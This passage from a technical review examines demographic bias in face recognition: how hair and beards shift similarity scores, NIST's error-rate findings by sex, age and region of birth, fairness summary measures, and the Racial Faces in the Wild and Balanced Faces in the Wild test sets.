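The preprint also mistakenly treated a 75% fall in d′ as a 75% fall in the gap between false match rates (FMR). d′ compares averages, but false matches come from the highest impostor scores. Suppose scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold gives men an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Women's FMR is then 6.6 times men's at a d′ of 0.509 and 1.7 times at a d′ of 0.129. For white people, the ratio falls only from 2.6 to 2.0. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*,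 Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that balanced training data can improve the averages, while deployed systems depend on the extreme scores.

The balanced sets are small. The selection kept only 684 of the 10,941 photos of white women in MORPH. The 684 matching photos of white men show 522 people, so at least 360 of them appear only once and cannot form a genuine pair. To check whether chance could explain the results, Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of the same size from the full collection. For Black people's impostor scores with ArcFace, the random samples had an average d′ of 0.503 and a standard deviation of 0.019, so chance cannot explain the fall to 0.129. For white people's genuine scores, the average was 0.402 and the standard deviation 0.252, so the balanced value of 0.004 is only 1.6 standard deviations below the average. The larger sets in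 the first two studies are better evidence that hair accounts for the gap in genuine scores.

### How a beard moves the scores

Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, measured how much of each photograph a beard covers. They outlined facial hair by hand in about 2,500 photos and trained a network to do the same. On the mugshots, the network's outlines matched the hand-drawn ones about as well as two people's outlines matched each other.

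Two photos of the same white man had an average similarity of 0.67 when he had no facial hair in one and a beard covered at least 10% of the other. The average was 0.74 when a beard covered at least 15% of both. The researchers also set a threshold for each racial group that gave an overall FMR of 1 in 10,000, then counted false matches by type of pair. The rates below are per 10,000 comparisons of different men.

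| Pair | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 2.55 | 1.28 |
| One clean-shaven, one with a beard over at least 10% of the photo | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Both with a beard over at least 15% of the photo | 3.61 | 10.01 |

Two different white men were about 26 times as likely to be falsely matched when both had large beards as when one was bearded and the other clean-shaven. The simplified mask model from the previous section may explain this. Like a mask, a beard becomes part of the embedding, so it raises the similarity score when both photos have one, even if they show different men, and lowers it when only one does, even if they show the same man.

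The clean-shaven pairs also help explain what Bhatta and colleagues found. Among Black men, two clean-shaven strangers match about 2.5 times as often as the average pair, and among white men about 1.3 times as often. Testing without beards therefore raises men's FMR, and more so for Black men, for whom ArcFace's impostor gap also fell much further. The gap seems to narrow largely because men lose the advantage beards gave them, which would not make the software any less likely to confuse two women.

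Because border staff can ask a traveller to remove a mask but not to shave, Ozturk and colleagues propose setting a separate threshold for each type of pair, according to the beards in the two photos. On men whose photos they had not used to choose the thresholds, this reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest FMR from about 11 to 1.8 for Black men and from 26 to 1.3 for white men. The figure for Black men leaves out two of the five trials, in which one type of pair produced no false matches. The researchers did not report how the new thresholds affected the FNMR.

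### A small moustache and a large beard

Other features of a beard matter besides its size. In *Facial Hair Area in Face Recognition Across Demographics*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared moustaches, chin beards and beards that run from one side of the face to the other. Few men wear a full beard without a moustache, so the researchers drew facial hair on mugshots of clean-shaven men. They filled each area with one of five textures or colours, including real beard texture, the person's average hair colour and plain white.

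The moustache had the largest effect on impostor scores, although it covered the fewest pixels. The chin beard covered more than twice as many, and the side-to-side beard more than 4.5 times as many. With real beard texture on white men, the moustache shifted impostor scores about five times as far as the chin beard did, and the side-to-side beard 2.5 times as far. Wu and colleagues infer that recognisers rely more on the centre of the face than on its edges. Genuine scores hardly changed when both photos of a man had the same facial hair.

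The contrast between hair and skin matters too. When the researchers filled the areas with the person's average skin colour, the pattern became inconsistent. In real photographs, the pattern was less consistent for Black men than for other groups, and Wu and colleagues suspect this is because dark facial hair stands out less against dark skin.

Training on more photos with moustaches helped somewhat. The researchers compared networks trained on equally large sets of photos, either with no moustaches or with a higher share of them than usual. For white men in MORPH, the higher share reduced the difference between the effects of moustaches and chin beards on impostor scores by about 22% with both photo collections they tried.

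Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, tested whether balancing facial hair in the training data would remove the differences in accuracy. They found 5,000 men with at least 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded photos each and trained networks on different mixtures, always with the same men and the same number of photos. Performance was best when between 30% and 70% of the photos showed facial hair, but no mixture removed the differences between types of pair. For white men, a network trained only on clean-shaven photos reached a d′ between genuine and impostor scores of 4.76 on mixed pairs and 5.36 on bearded pairs. With half the photos bearded, the values rose to 5.00 and 5.65, but the difference between them did not shrink. Public models trained on up to 12 million photos, compared with 120,000 for these networks, were far more accurate but had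 larger differences between types of pair.

The same experiments show how beards can distort a comparison between racial groups. With the largest public model, white men had the higher d′ when both photos showed clean-shaven faces, but Black men had the higher d′ when one or both showed facial hair. A tester could therefore reverse the ranking by changing the share of bearded men in the test. The shares differ in practice. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) reports that more than 75% of the photos of Asian men showed clean-shaven faces and fewer than 6% showed a side-to-side beard.

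### The beard test in the Goldilocks sets

The Goldilocks collection from the first section provides a standard test of these effects. Wu and colleagues named its beard set Hadrian. They left out genuine pairs with photos taken more than five years apart so that aging would not add to the difficulty. They also limited each photo to three genuine and three impostor pairs so that a few difficult photos could not dominate the result. After checking the pairs by eye, they discarded 822 in which the beards did not fit the set's design and 44 with wrong identities.

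The five recognition methods averaged 94.9% on Hadrian when trained on the photo collection Glint360K, and 92.0% and 90.9% when trained on two others. Training data therefore affects how well a network handles beards, even though balancing beards did not close the gap in the other study. ArcFace, trained on the collection that gave the 92.0% average, scored 97.17% for Black men and 86.27% for white men. This agrees with the earlier finding that mixed pairs and large beards cause more trouble for white men.

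Removing beards from a test is not enough to make accuracy equal for women and men. Eclipse, the collection's set of very bright and very dark faces, contains no beards, yet ArcFace scored only 73.33% on it for Black women, almost 22 points less than for Black men. The researchers had similar numbers of candidate pairs for these two groups, so choosing harder pairs from a larger pool can't explain much of the difference. However, they took the women's photos from slightly more extreme ends of the brightness range and did not match the hair on people's heads.

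### New hairstyles and head coverings

A change of hairstyle affects similarity scores much as a new beard does. Bhatta and colleagues grouped mugshots of white women by whether hair filled less than 25% or more than 50% of the crop. Pairs with one photo from each group had lower scores, whether they showed the same woman or two different women. Pairs showing the same woman scored higher when both photos had little hair than when both had a lot.

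*State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), a survey of what makes a photo suitable for recognition, found no studies of how head coverings affect it. The survey argued that a covering that hides only hair could have hardly any effect. The Notre Dame results give some reason to doubt this, because a headscarf worn in only one of the two photos being compared changes the visible hair at least as much as a new haircut does.

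*CounterFace* (2024) describes a test set of synthetic faces, which let researchers change one feature and leave the rest alone. The recogniser MagFace failed to match women more often than men when the edit added sunglasses, but failed more often on men when it added shoulder-length hair. Adding beards to women's faces caused extra failures for Amazon's commercial service and another recogniser. Combinations of features that are rare in the training photos may be hard for a network to ignore, which the researchers suggest as the reason for an unusual result with thick beards on East Asian men.

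Hair also misleads people. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), participants sometimes rejected genuine photos of a suspect because the hairstyle had changed. The researchers noticed this during the study and did not test it separately, but it matters for police searches because an investigator picking from a list of similar faces may make the same mistake as the software.

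### How far the explanation reaches

There is strong evidence that hair causes women's extra false non-matches in frontal photos taken in good light. With the same recogniser, changing only the selection and masking of photos closed or reversed the gap for both white and Black people. The evidence that hair explains women's extra false matches is weaker. Beards and baldness account for part of that gap, and in some tests most of it. Face shape may account for the rest, but none of these studies isolated its effect.

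Most of this evidence comes from MORPH, which the group chose because its uniform photos leave fewer accidental differences between the women's and men's pictures. To address the objection that the result may be peculiar to mugshots, the group repeated the tests on other photos. The Notre Dame photographs gave similar results, but people posed for those indoors too. In the celebrity photos, the only set from the web, the gap in false non-matches shrank but did not close. Albiero and colleagues attribute this to other factors that vary in web photos, and Bhatta and colleagues accept that hair may matter less there. The method is also hard to transfer to other kinds of photos. *Distill and De-bias* (2021) notes that segmentation cannot be used on faces at extreme angles. It instead located points along the edge of the face and covered everything outside them.

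Selecting photos of women and men with the same outline of hair is also a weaker test of cause than altering the photos, because the two groups may still differ in age, makeup or photo quality. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) makes this argument against ordinary test collections in general and proposes synthetic faces with controlled changes instead.

Hair may also lower women's similarity scores more than men's when it covers the same amount of the face. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) covered equal shares of women's and men's pictures and found that similarity fell further for women in almost every test. With VGG-16, an older network, covering 1% of the picture lowered similarity by 0.116 for women and 0.080 for men. If that holds for hair, part of the gap between women and men comes from how the network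 responds to a covered face.

Albiero and Bowyer went too far in concluding that the gap was largely due to hairstyles and biology and "not to face recognition methods and training datasets". A recogniser that loses accuracy when hair covers the cheeks has a weakness, whatever the reason for the hairstyle, and the beard experiments show that training can reduce such weaknesses. The group itself says in the 2021 paper that developers should aim for more equal accuracy. The false match gap also persists in recent tests. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that women's FMR was 1.7 to 2.7 times men's across six recognisers.

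Bhatta and colleagues suggest that staff who control the photograph could ask people to pull their hair back. This should help a woman match her own reference photo. It would also make different women's hair look more alike, and in the group's experiments, similar hair raised the similarity scores between photos of different people. An operator would have to measure both the false non-match rate and the false match rate before adopting the rule.

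## NIST's measurements of error rates by sex, age and region of birth

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of bias in face software, tested how accurately programs classify a person's sex from one photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs got the person's sex wrong for up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Face recognition is a different task, which involves deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A program that mistakes a woman for a man in every picture could still recognise her if her pictures produce similar embeddings.

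NIST measured the corresponding differences in recognition itself. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280), ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The report is still the largest single source on the subject, and NIST has since added regular tests and new ways to summarise the results.

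### The 2019 report

The photographs came from US government files: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and pictures of travellers at the border. Except for the border pictures, most met official standards for portraits. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other collections, NIST used country of birth instead and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable guide to ethnicity.

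The choice of impostor pairs greatly affects the results of such a test. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which a leading commercial algorithm made about 100 times as many false matches between strangers of the same age, sex and race as between strangers paired at random. A low false match rate (FMR) on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well an algorithm tells two young Kenyan women apart.

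| | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size of the gap between groups | 10 to more than 100 times | less than 3 times |
| Race, in mugshots | highest for American Indians, raised for Black and Asian people | higher for Asian people and American Indians, lowest for Black people |
| Region of birth | highest for West and East Africans and East Asians, lowest for Eastern Europeans (application portraits) | higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean (border photos) |
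| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | higher for children and the elderly | often higher for younger people, especially in mugshots |

Most algorithms had these gaps in false match rates, but the size of the gaps varied so much that Grother and colleagues declined to average across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. An operator normally runs one algorithm, so that algorithm's results matter more to the operator than any statement about face recognition as a whole.

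Some algorithms developed in China were exceptions to the usual order of the groups, with low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Grother reported in slides from 2022 that some Chinese algorithms had higher false match rates for Europeans. In NIST's press release on the 2019 report, he called the results for Asian-developed algorithms an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might make outcomes more equal. He inferred this from where the developers work, since NIST did not examine their training data.

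NIST tested one-to-many search on 1.6 million mugshots and found that many algorithms produced more false positives for Black women. Algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks were exceptions. Their false positive identification rate (FPIR) stayed stable across groups, and for some of them NIST could detect no difference. Their FPIR also hardly depended on the size of the gallery.

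An algorithm can produce both results by rescaling the scores after comparing a face with the whole gallery. Suppose two women who are not in the gallery each have a highest score of 0.45. The first woman's scores average 0.30 and the second's average 0.10, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first woman's highest score is then three standard deviations above her average, while the second's is seven above hers. Using this distance instead of the raw score adjusts for a face that resembles many others. A one-to-one comparison has no gallery from which to compute the average.

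### Why the two errors have different causes

Differences between groups in false non-matches depend heavily on the photographs. With the application portraits, error rates were so low that NIST could hardly measure a gap between groups. Error rates rose when the algorithms compared these portraits with border photos, and were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. In mugshots, however, Black people had the lowest false non-match rate (FNMR). Grother and colleagues attribute this difference between border photos and mugshots to image quality. Police take mugshots with equipment and lighting meant to produce good pictures of people of every race.

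The mugshots and the border photos show different people, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Grother and colleagues also caution that the mugshot result may reflect the time between a person's two photos, since aging strongly affects false non-matches.

One group's genuine and impostor scores may also both be higher. In an earlier study from the Florida Institute of Technology, four algorithms made more false matches and fewer false non-matches on African Americans than on white people. Somewhat higher scores of both kinds produce this pattern when the groups share a single threshold. Part of the low FNMR for Black people in mugshots could therefore have the same cause as their high FMR.

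Many academic researchers set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same FMR, and then compare false non-match rates (FNMR). Grother and colleagues object that this hides the difference in false matches, which is usually larger than the difference in false non-matches. They also object that it misstates the FNMR people would experience in a deployed system, which applies one threshold to everyone.

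Differences in false match rates persist even in excellent photographs. The hundredfold gaps between countries came from the application portraits, where the gaps in false non-matches nearly disappeared. An article in Tech Policy Press criticized NIST for testing on better images than real deployments produce. NIST replies that large gaps in false matches occur even without poor photographs. Poor photographs can widen or narrow these gaps, depending on the algorithm, and NIST has not yet worked out when each happens.

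In the same slides, NIST says the differences arise because developers train on data with too little diversity and do not train their networks to produce equal false match rates. The results for Chinese algorithms support this explanation. If East Asian faces were simply more alike than European ones, algorithms from China should have had the same difficulty with them. Training data is a less convincing explanation for the differences by sex and age, because these recurred across datasets and algorithms. Hair and beards may account for part of the gap between women and men, as the Notre Dame experiments suggest.

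### Two measures of inequality

An algorithm tested on five regions, five age groups and two sexes has 50 false match rates, and buyers want one number that summarizes them. Early proposals included the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Swiss institute Idiap, and NIST's Inequity Rate. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) applied both to a large set of real error rates because hardly anyone had used or checked them. Idiap's measure runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect balance, and uses differences between error rates. False match rates of 1 and 100 in 100,000 differ by a factor of 100 but by only 0.00099 in absolute terms, so the gap barely changes the result. Schuckers (2023) notes that this scaling problem led to a new measure based on the Gini coefficient.

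In July 2022, NIST published a draft report on such measures, NISTIR 8429. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes how the agency found none of them perfect but preferred the highest error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The international standard ISO/IEC (2024) 19795-10 adopted this measure for comparisons of more than two groups, along with the Gini coefficient. For n groups with error rates r₁ to rₙ and an ordinary average of r̄:

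max over geometric mean = max(rᵢ) / (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2 n² r̄)

If four groups have false match rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8 per 100,000, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product, 64, which is 2.83. The worst rate, 8, is 2.83 times that mean. The two results are the same only because of the numbers in this example. A ratio of 1 would mean that all groups had the same rate.

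The Gini coefficient, which economists have used for about a century to measure income inequality, compares every group with every other. The six differences in error rate here are 1, 3, 7, 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 23, or 46 when each pair counts in both directions. The average rate is 3.75, so the coefficient is 46 / (2 × 16 × 3.75), or 0.38. A coefficient of zero means that all groups have the same rate. With four groups, the maximum coefficient is 0.75, reached when one group has all the errors. A small-sample correction multiplies the coefficient by n / (n − 1), here 4/3, which raises the maximum to 1 and the result to 0.51. Readers comparing Gini values from two reports need to know whether each used the correction.

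NIST's web page leaves the 2 out of the denominator when describing its Gini column. Following that description would double the values and allow some above 1, but NIST's slides give the range as 0 to 1.

Neither measure identifies the group with the most errors. The standard covers characteristics such as sex, age, height, skin lightness and ethnicity, but not the causes of any differences measured. Its introduction mentions hairstyles, makeup, glasses and masks as relevant but does not discuss them explicitly. A tester could therefore follow the standard and still report a difference between women and men that is partly due to hair.

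### When the rates are very small

Ratios can be misleading when some rates are close to zero. The table shows four invented algorithms, each with four groups.

| Algorithm | False matches per 100,000 | Max over geometric mean | Gini, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2.83 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.1, 2, 4, 8 | 5.03 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 1 | 31.6 | 0.72 |
| D | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

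B differs from A only in making fewer errors for the group that already had the fewest, but it scores as less fair on both measures. C has the worst values in the table, even though its highest group rate is no higher than A's lowest. A buyer who looked only at the summary measures would choose D because its rate is the same for every group, but D makes at least 100 times as many false matches as C for each group.

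The problem is smaller in NIST's table of false matches than in this example, because NIST sets every algorithm to the same overall FMR. An algorithm like D would need a stricter threshold to meet that rate, which would raise its FNMR. NIST does not equalize FNMR in the same way, so in the table of false non-matches, an algorithm that rejects 0.1% of genuine pairs from one region and 0.4% from another looks less fair than one that rejects 5% from every region.

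If any error rate is exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero and the ratio is undefined. Howard (2022) listed this among the unresolved questions while the ISO standard was still a draft.

Small counts also make the measures unreliable. Suppose four groups have the same true FMR of 1 in 100,000, and a tester makes 200,000 comparisons for each. The expected count is two false matches per group, but counts of 1, 1, 2 and 4 could easily occur by chance. They give a max over geometric mean of 2.38 even though the true rates are equal. Schuckers points out that researchers have made little use of statistical methods to separate such chance variation from real gaps. In 2021 Grother said that NIST needed more data for a useful measure of false non-match gaps, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*. The final ISO standard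 includes sections on uncertainty and sample size.

For false matches, the gaps in NIST's results are far too large for chance to explain. In 2022, the worst group's false non-match rate (FNMR) was almost always between one and two times the geometric mean across groups. Biometric Update reported that the same ratio for the false match rate (FMR) ran from just over 6 to more than 300. The company Corsight announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for women and men in the Black and white test groups. Even if that is correct, the FMR of its worst group in NIST's test was 20.63 times the geometric mean, while the ratio for FNMR was 1.01.

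### The current one-to-one test

NIST now publishes these measures for each algorithm in its one-to-one test. For false matches, it compares high-quality frontal portraits of strangers who share sex, age group and region of birth, and sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. For false non-matches, it compares medium-quality airport photos with good reference portraits, at a stricter threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00001. Because the thresholds differ, an operator cannot use the two tables to get both error rates for one group at the same threshold, which is the information the 2019 report urged everyone to publish.

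A chart in NIST's slides shows results for an Innovatrics algorithm at the threshold for an overall FMR of 0.00003. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 and under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the older Nigerian women is about 220 times that for the young Polish men and more than 460 times the overall rate. Even the Polish men's rate is about twice the overall rate, presumably because the overall figure also includes pairs that are easier to tell apart.

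The chart also shows why results by a single characteristic can understate a problem. Sex, age and region each raise the FMR, and the increases combine. For example, one column in NIST's table compares women with men using geometric means over 25 combinations of region and age, so a moderate value there can hide a much higher rate for old women from one region.

### The one-to-many test and its gallery

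For searches, NIST uses a gallery of 727,975 border photos of 349,746 adults from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, whom it divides by region and sex into eight groups. It searches this gallery with 858,098 good-quality application portraits of 654,431 people, only some of whom are in the gallery. NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery produce a false alarm, and then tests the other groups at the same threshold.

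One of the algorithms in NIST's examples had an FPIR about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Since the rate for Eastern European women was 0.2%, about 40% of searches for East Asian women and 4% of searches for West African women would have returned a false match when the woman was not in the database. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than about three times that of Eastern European women.

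These ratios depend partly on how many people from each group are in the gallery. A woman is most likely to be confused with other women from her own region, and the gallery has 94,115 East Asian women but only 10,675 West African women. NIST therefore also calculates an implied FMR by dividing each group's FPIR by the number of people from that group in the gallery. This division becomes inaccurate at an FPIR as high as 40%, so the table below uses the full formula from the first section instead. It starts from NIST's rounded ratios, and the last column estimates the results if the gallery held 27,994 women from each region.

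| Women from | Number in gallery | FPIR | Implied FMR, per million | FPIR with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 0.2% | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| East Asia | 94,115 | 40% | 5.4 | 14% |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 3.8% | 3.6 | 10% |

In the actual gallery, East Asian women had more than ten times as many false alarms as West African women. If the gallery had held equal numbers of each group, they would have had only about one and a half times as many. The small number of West African women in the gallery had hidden most of the algorithm's difficulty with them. Even with equal numbers, both groups would have far more false alarms than Eastern European women, so the unequal gallery did not create the main disparity.

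The estimate assumes that the algorithm compares the search image with each gallery entry separately. It also leaves out false matches between groups, which are rare in NIST's gallery because the regions are far apart. They may matter more in other galleries, and NIST found significant false match rates between males and females aged 12 to 20. A police force or shop would need to consider its own gallery, because adding people from one group increases false alarms for anyone who resembles them.

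The number of false alarms also depends on whose faces the operator searches. For every 1,000 women from each region who walk past a camera and are not in NIST's gallery, the algorithm above would flag about 2 Eastern European, 38 West African and 400 East Asian women. The total rises if the cameras are in a neighbourhood where many residents belong to a group with a high false alarm rate, even with the same gallery and software.

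NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the highest FPIR. In this case, the FMR for East Asian women would have to fall by a factor of about 250 to bring their FPIR down to 0.2%. The stricter threshold would cause the system to miss more people from every group who are in the gallery. An algorithm with smaller gaps between groups avoids many of these extra misses. The tests of British police systems, covered in a later section, show how much the choice of threshold matters in practice.

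### The 2026 updates

*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST's September 2026 update changed the order of the leading algorithms in the one-to-one test, but the gaps between demographic groups persisted. Singal also reports, in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026), that the differences in accuracy between companies in one-to-many search had narrowed by August.

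Closer competition on accuracy does not necessarily make false match rates more equal across groups. NIST ranks algorithms mainly by how few genuine matches they miss at a fixed false positive rate, and it noted in its 2019 report that this gives developers a strong reason to reduce false negatives overall. An algorithm can therefore move up the ranking without lowering its false match rate for the worst-affected group.

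However, accurate algorithms can also have small demographic gaps. Idemia says it came first in most of the one-to-many scenarios in August, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). In 2019, Idemia was one of the developers whose search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. NIST said in a press release that year that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

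In October 2026, NIST began requiring new participants in the one-to-many test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparison (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). This should keep out some of the weakest algorithms, so if the spread of results narrows in future tables, part of the change may come from the entry rule rather than better software.

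### The argument that the rates are too low to matter

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a US trade group's reply to the 2019 report, argues that large ratios exaggerate small differences. With one algorithm in NIST's mugshot test, the FMR was 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, which is ten times the rate for white men but still only 1 in 1,000. Of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots, only four had an FMR above 1% for any group defined by sex or race.

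This is a reasonable point for one-to-one checks. Even at the higher rate, an impostor who picks up a stranger's phone fails 99.9% of the time, and most people never face an impostor. The errors users notice are false non-matches, which have become rare. According to Biometric Update, an algorithm that ranked 112th for comparing border photos wrongly rejected only about 1.1% of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in a million.

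The argument is much weaker for searches, because each comparison adds another chance of a false match. The association says that small galleries, such as the 250 passengers on a flight, limit false positives. But if all 250 belong to the same group as the person searched for, an FMR of 0.1% gives an FPIR of 22%, and an FMR of 0.01% gives an FPIR of 2.5%. An airline would use a stricter threshold. If that reduced both FMRs by a factor of 100, the FPIRs would be 0.25% and 0.025%, and the tenfold gap would remain.

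Boarding is also a mild example because nearly everyone at the gate is in the gallery. A false alarm can occur only with someone who is not, such as a stowaway, and the consequences fall mostly on the airline. When a stadium checks faces against a watchlist, nearly everyone who passes the camera is absent from the gallery, and NIST notes in its slides that false alarms there harm bystanders.

The association also questions one of the most extreme results. An accurate algorithm had an FMR of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for those born in neighbouring Ethiopia, which has a closely related ethnic majority. Ethnicity alone seems unlikely to cause a fourteenfold difference, and the association suggests photographic conditions or labelling errors as causes. If a database lists one person under two identities, for instance, a correct match counts as a false one. These possibilities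 are a good reason to distrust the Somali figure, but they do not explain the high rates across West Africa and East Asia, or why those rates differ between developers.

Both the trade group and ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong*, a reply from a US think tank, stress that the best algorithms had "undetectable" differences. This is correct, but it applies only to false positives in one-to-many search and to a limited number of developers. ITIF also notes that the best algorithms had false negative rates below 1% for Black women and white men, while the worst missed up to 99% of both Black and white people. An operator's choice of algorithm can therefore affect the false negative rate far more than a person's demographic group does.

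In its reply, the trade group said that US police had used face recognition for more than a decade without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to misidentification by March 2026. These cases do not by themselves confirm that NIST's false match gaps cause wrongful arrests, because investigators often search without a threshold, and the person who picks from the returned faces then plays a large part in the error.

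The case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid matches NIST's findings more closely. Its system compared camera images of shoppers with a list of suspected shoplifters and produced thousands of false matches. Federal regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. They noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, but they compared stores, not individual shoppers, so differences in cameras or lists may also have contributed.

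## Racial Faces in the Wild and the limits of balanced data

NIST can compare groups because it has millions of government photos with a record of each person's country of birth. University researchers can rarely get such records, so they collect celebrity photos from the web and sort the people into groups themselves. The older academic test sets contain too few people who are not white. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) reports that white people make up 70% of Labeled Faces in the Wild and 85% of CASIA-WebFace, a popular training set. *SynthFaces* (2026) gives the share of white faces in five standard tests as 63% to 88%.

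### The four groups

Wang and colleagues built Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) from MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photos. They selected Asian and Indian celebrities by the nationality listed in FreeBase, an online database. For the Caucasian and African groups, they used Face++, a commercial service that estimates race from a photo, and kept a person only if most of their photos were assigned the same race. They checked some uncertain cases by hand. Each group has about 10,000 photos of 2,500 to 3,000 people. The researchers removed anyone who also appeared in CASIA-WebFace or VGGFace2, because a network recognizes people from its training data unrealistically well.

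The standard test has 6,000 pairs per group, half genuine and half impostor, in the format of Labeled Faces in the Wild. To keep scores away from 100%, the researchers used cosine similarity to choose hard pairs, such as photos of one person that look different and photos of two people who look alike. They also recommend a fuller test on all possible pairs, about 14,000 of them genuine and 50 million impostor. The table gives percentage accuracy on the hard pairs for four commercial services and four academic models.

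| System | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 87.6 | 82.8 | 79.7 | 75.8 |
| Face++ | 93.9 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| Baidu | 89.1 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 78.0 |
| Amazon | 90.5 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| Center loss | 87.2 | 81.9 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| SphereFace | 90.8 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 82.3 |
| ArcFace | 92.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| VGGFace2 | 89.9 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 83.4 |

On average, the systems made nearly twice as many errors on African faces as on Caucasian ones. The same ArcFace model scored 99.4% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which did not reveal this gap. The two Chinese companies, Face++ and Baidu, did much better on Asian faces than Microsoft and Amazon, which agrees with NIST's results for Chinese algorithms. These systems date from 2018, and the academic ArcFace model had trained on only half a million photos.

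### One threshold for everyone

The usual RFW protocol finds the best threshold for each group separately, which hides differences that appear at a shared threshold. Suppose group A has these invented scores:

- Genuine: 0.80, 0.74, 0.69, 0.64, 0.60, 0.56, 0.52, 0.48, 0.44, 0.30
- Impostor: 0.36, 0.33, 0.24, 0.20, 0.17, 0.13, 0.10, 0.06, 0.03, −0.02

Group B has the same scores plus 0.15, so its best threshold is also 0.15 higher.

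| Threshold | FMR, A | FNMR, A | FMR, B | FNMR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own best (A 0.40, B 0.55) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.40 for both | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.50 for both | 0% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.55 for both | 0% | 40% | 0% | 10% |

The system reaches 95% accuracy on each group at that group's best threshold, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would show no difference between them. At a shared threshold of 0.40, the system accepts one in five of group B's impostor pairs and none of group A's. At 0.55, it rejects four times as many genuine pairs from group A as from group B.

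Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition*, measured this effect on their test set, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW). It has 25 photos each of 800 people from VGGFace2, divided equally into eight subgroups by gender and ethnicity (Asian, Black, Indian or white). The researchers found candidates with software that estimates ethnicity from names and faces, then chose the final 100 for each subgroup by hand. With the SphereFace network and a single threshold for all subgroups, FMRs differed between subgroups by up to a factor of two, and women's were generally above the intended rate. Nearly all false matches were between people of the same subgroup.

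*DenseFace* (2026) notes that many papers still summarise bias as the standard deviation of the four RFW accuracies and argues for comparing FMRs at a shared threshold instead, as NIST does.

### Adjusting thresholds and scores

The obvious remedy is to give each group its own threshold. In the example, thresholds of 0.40 and 0.55 eliminate the difference. When Robinson and colleagues tried this on BFW, every subgroup's FMR came close to the target. At a target of 1 in 10,000, the average share of genuine pairs accepted also rose slightly, from 47.4% to 47.9%.

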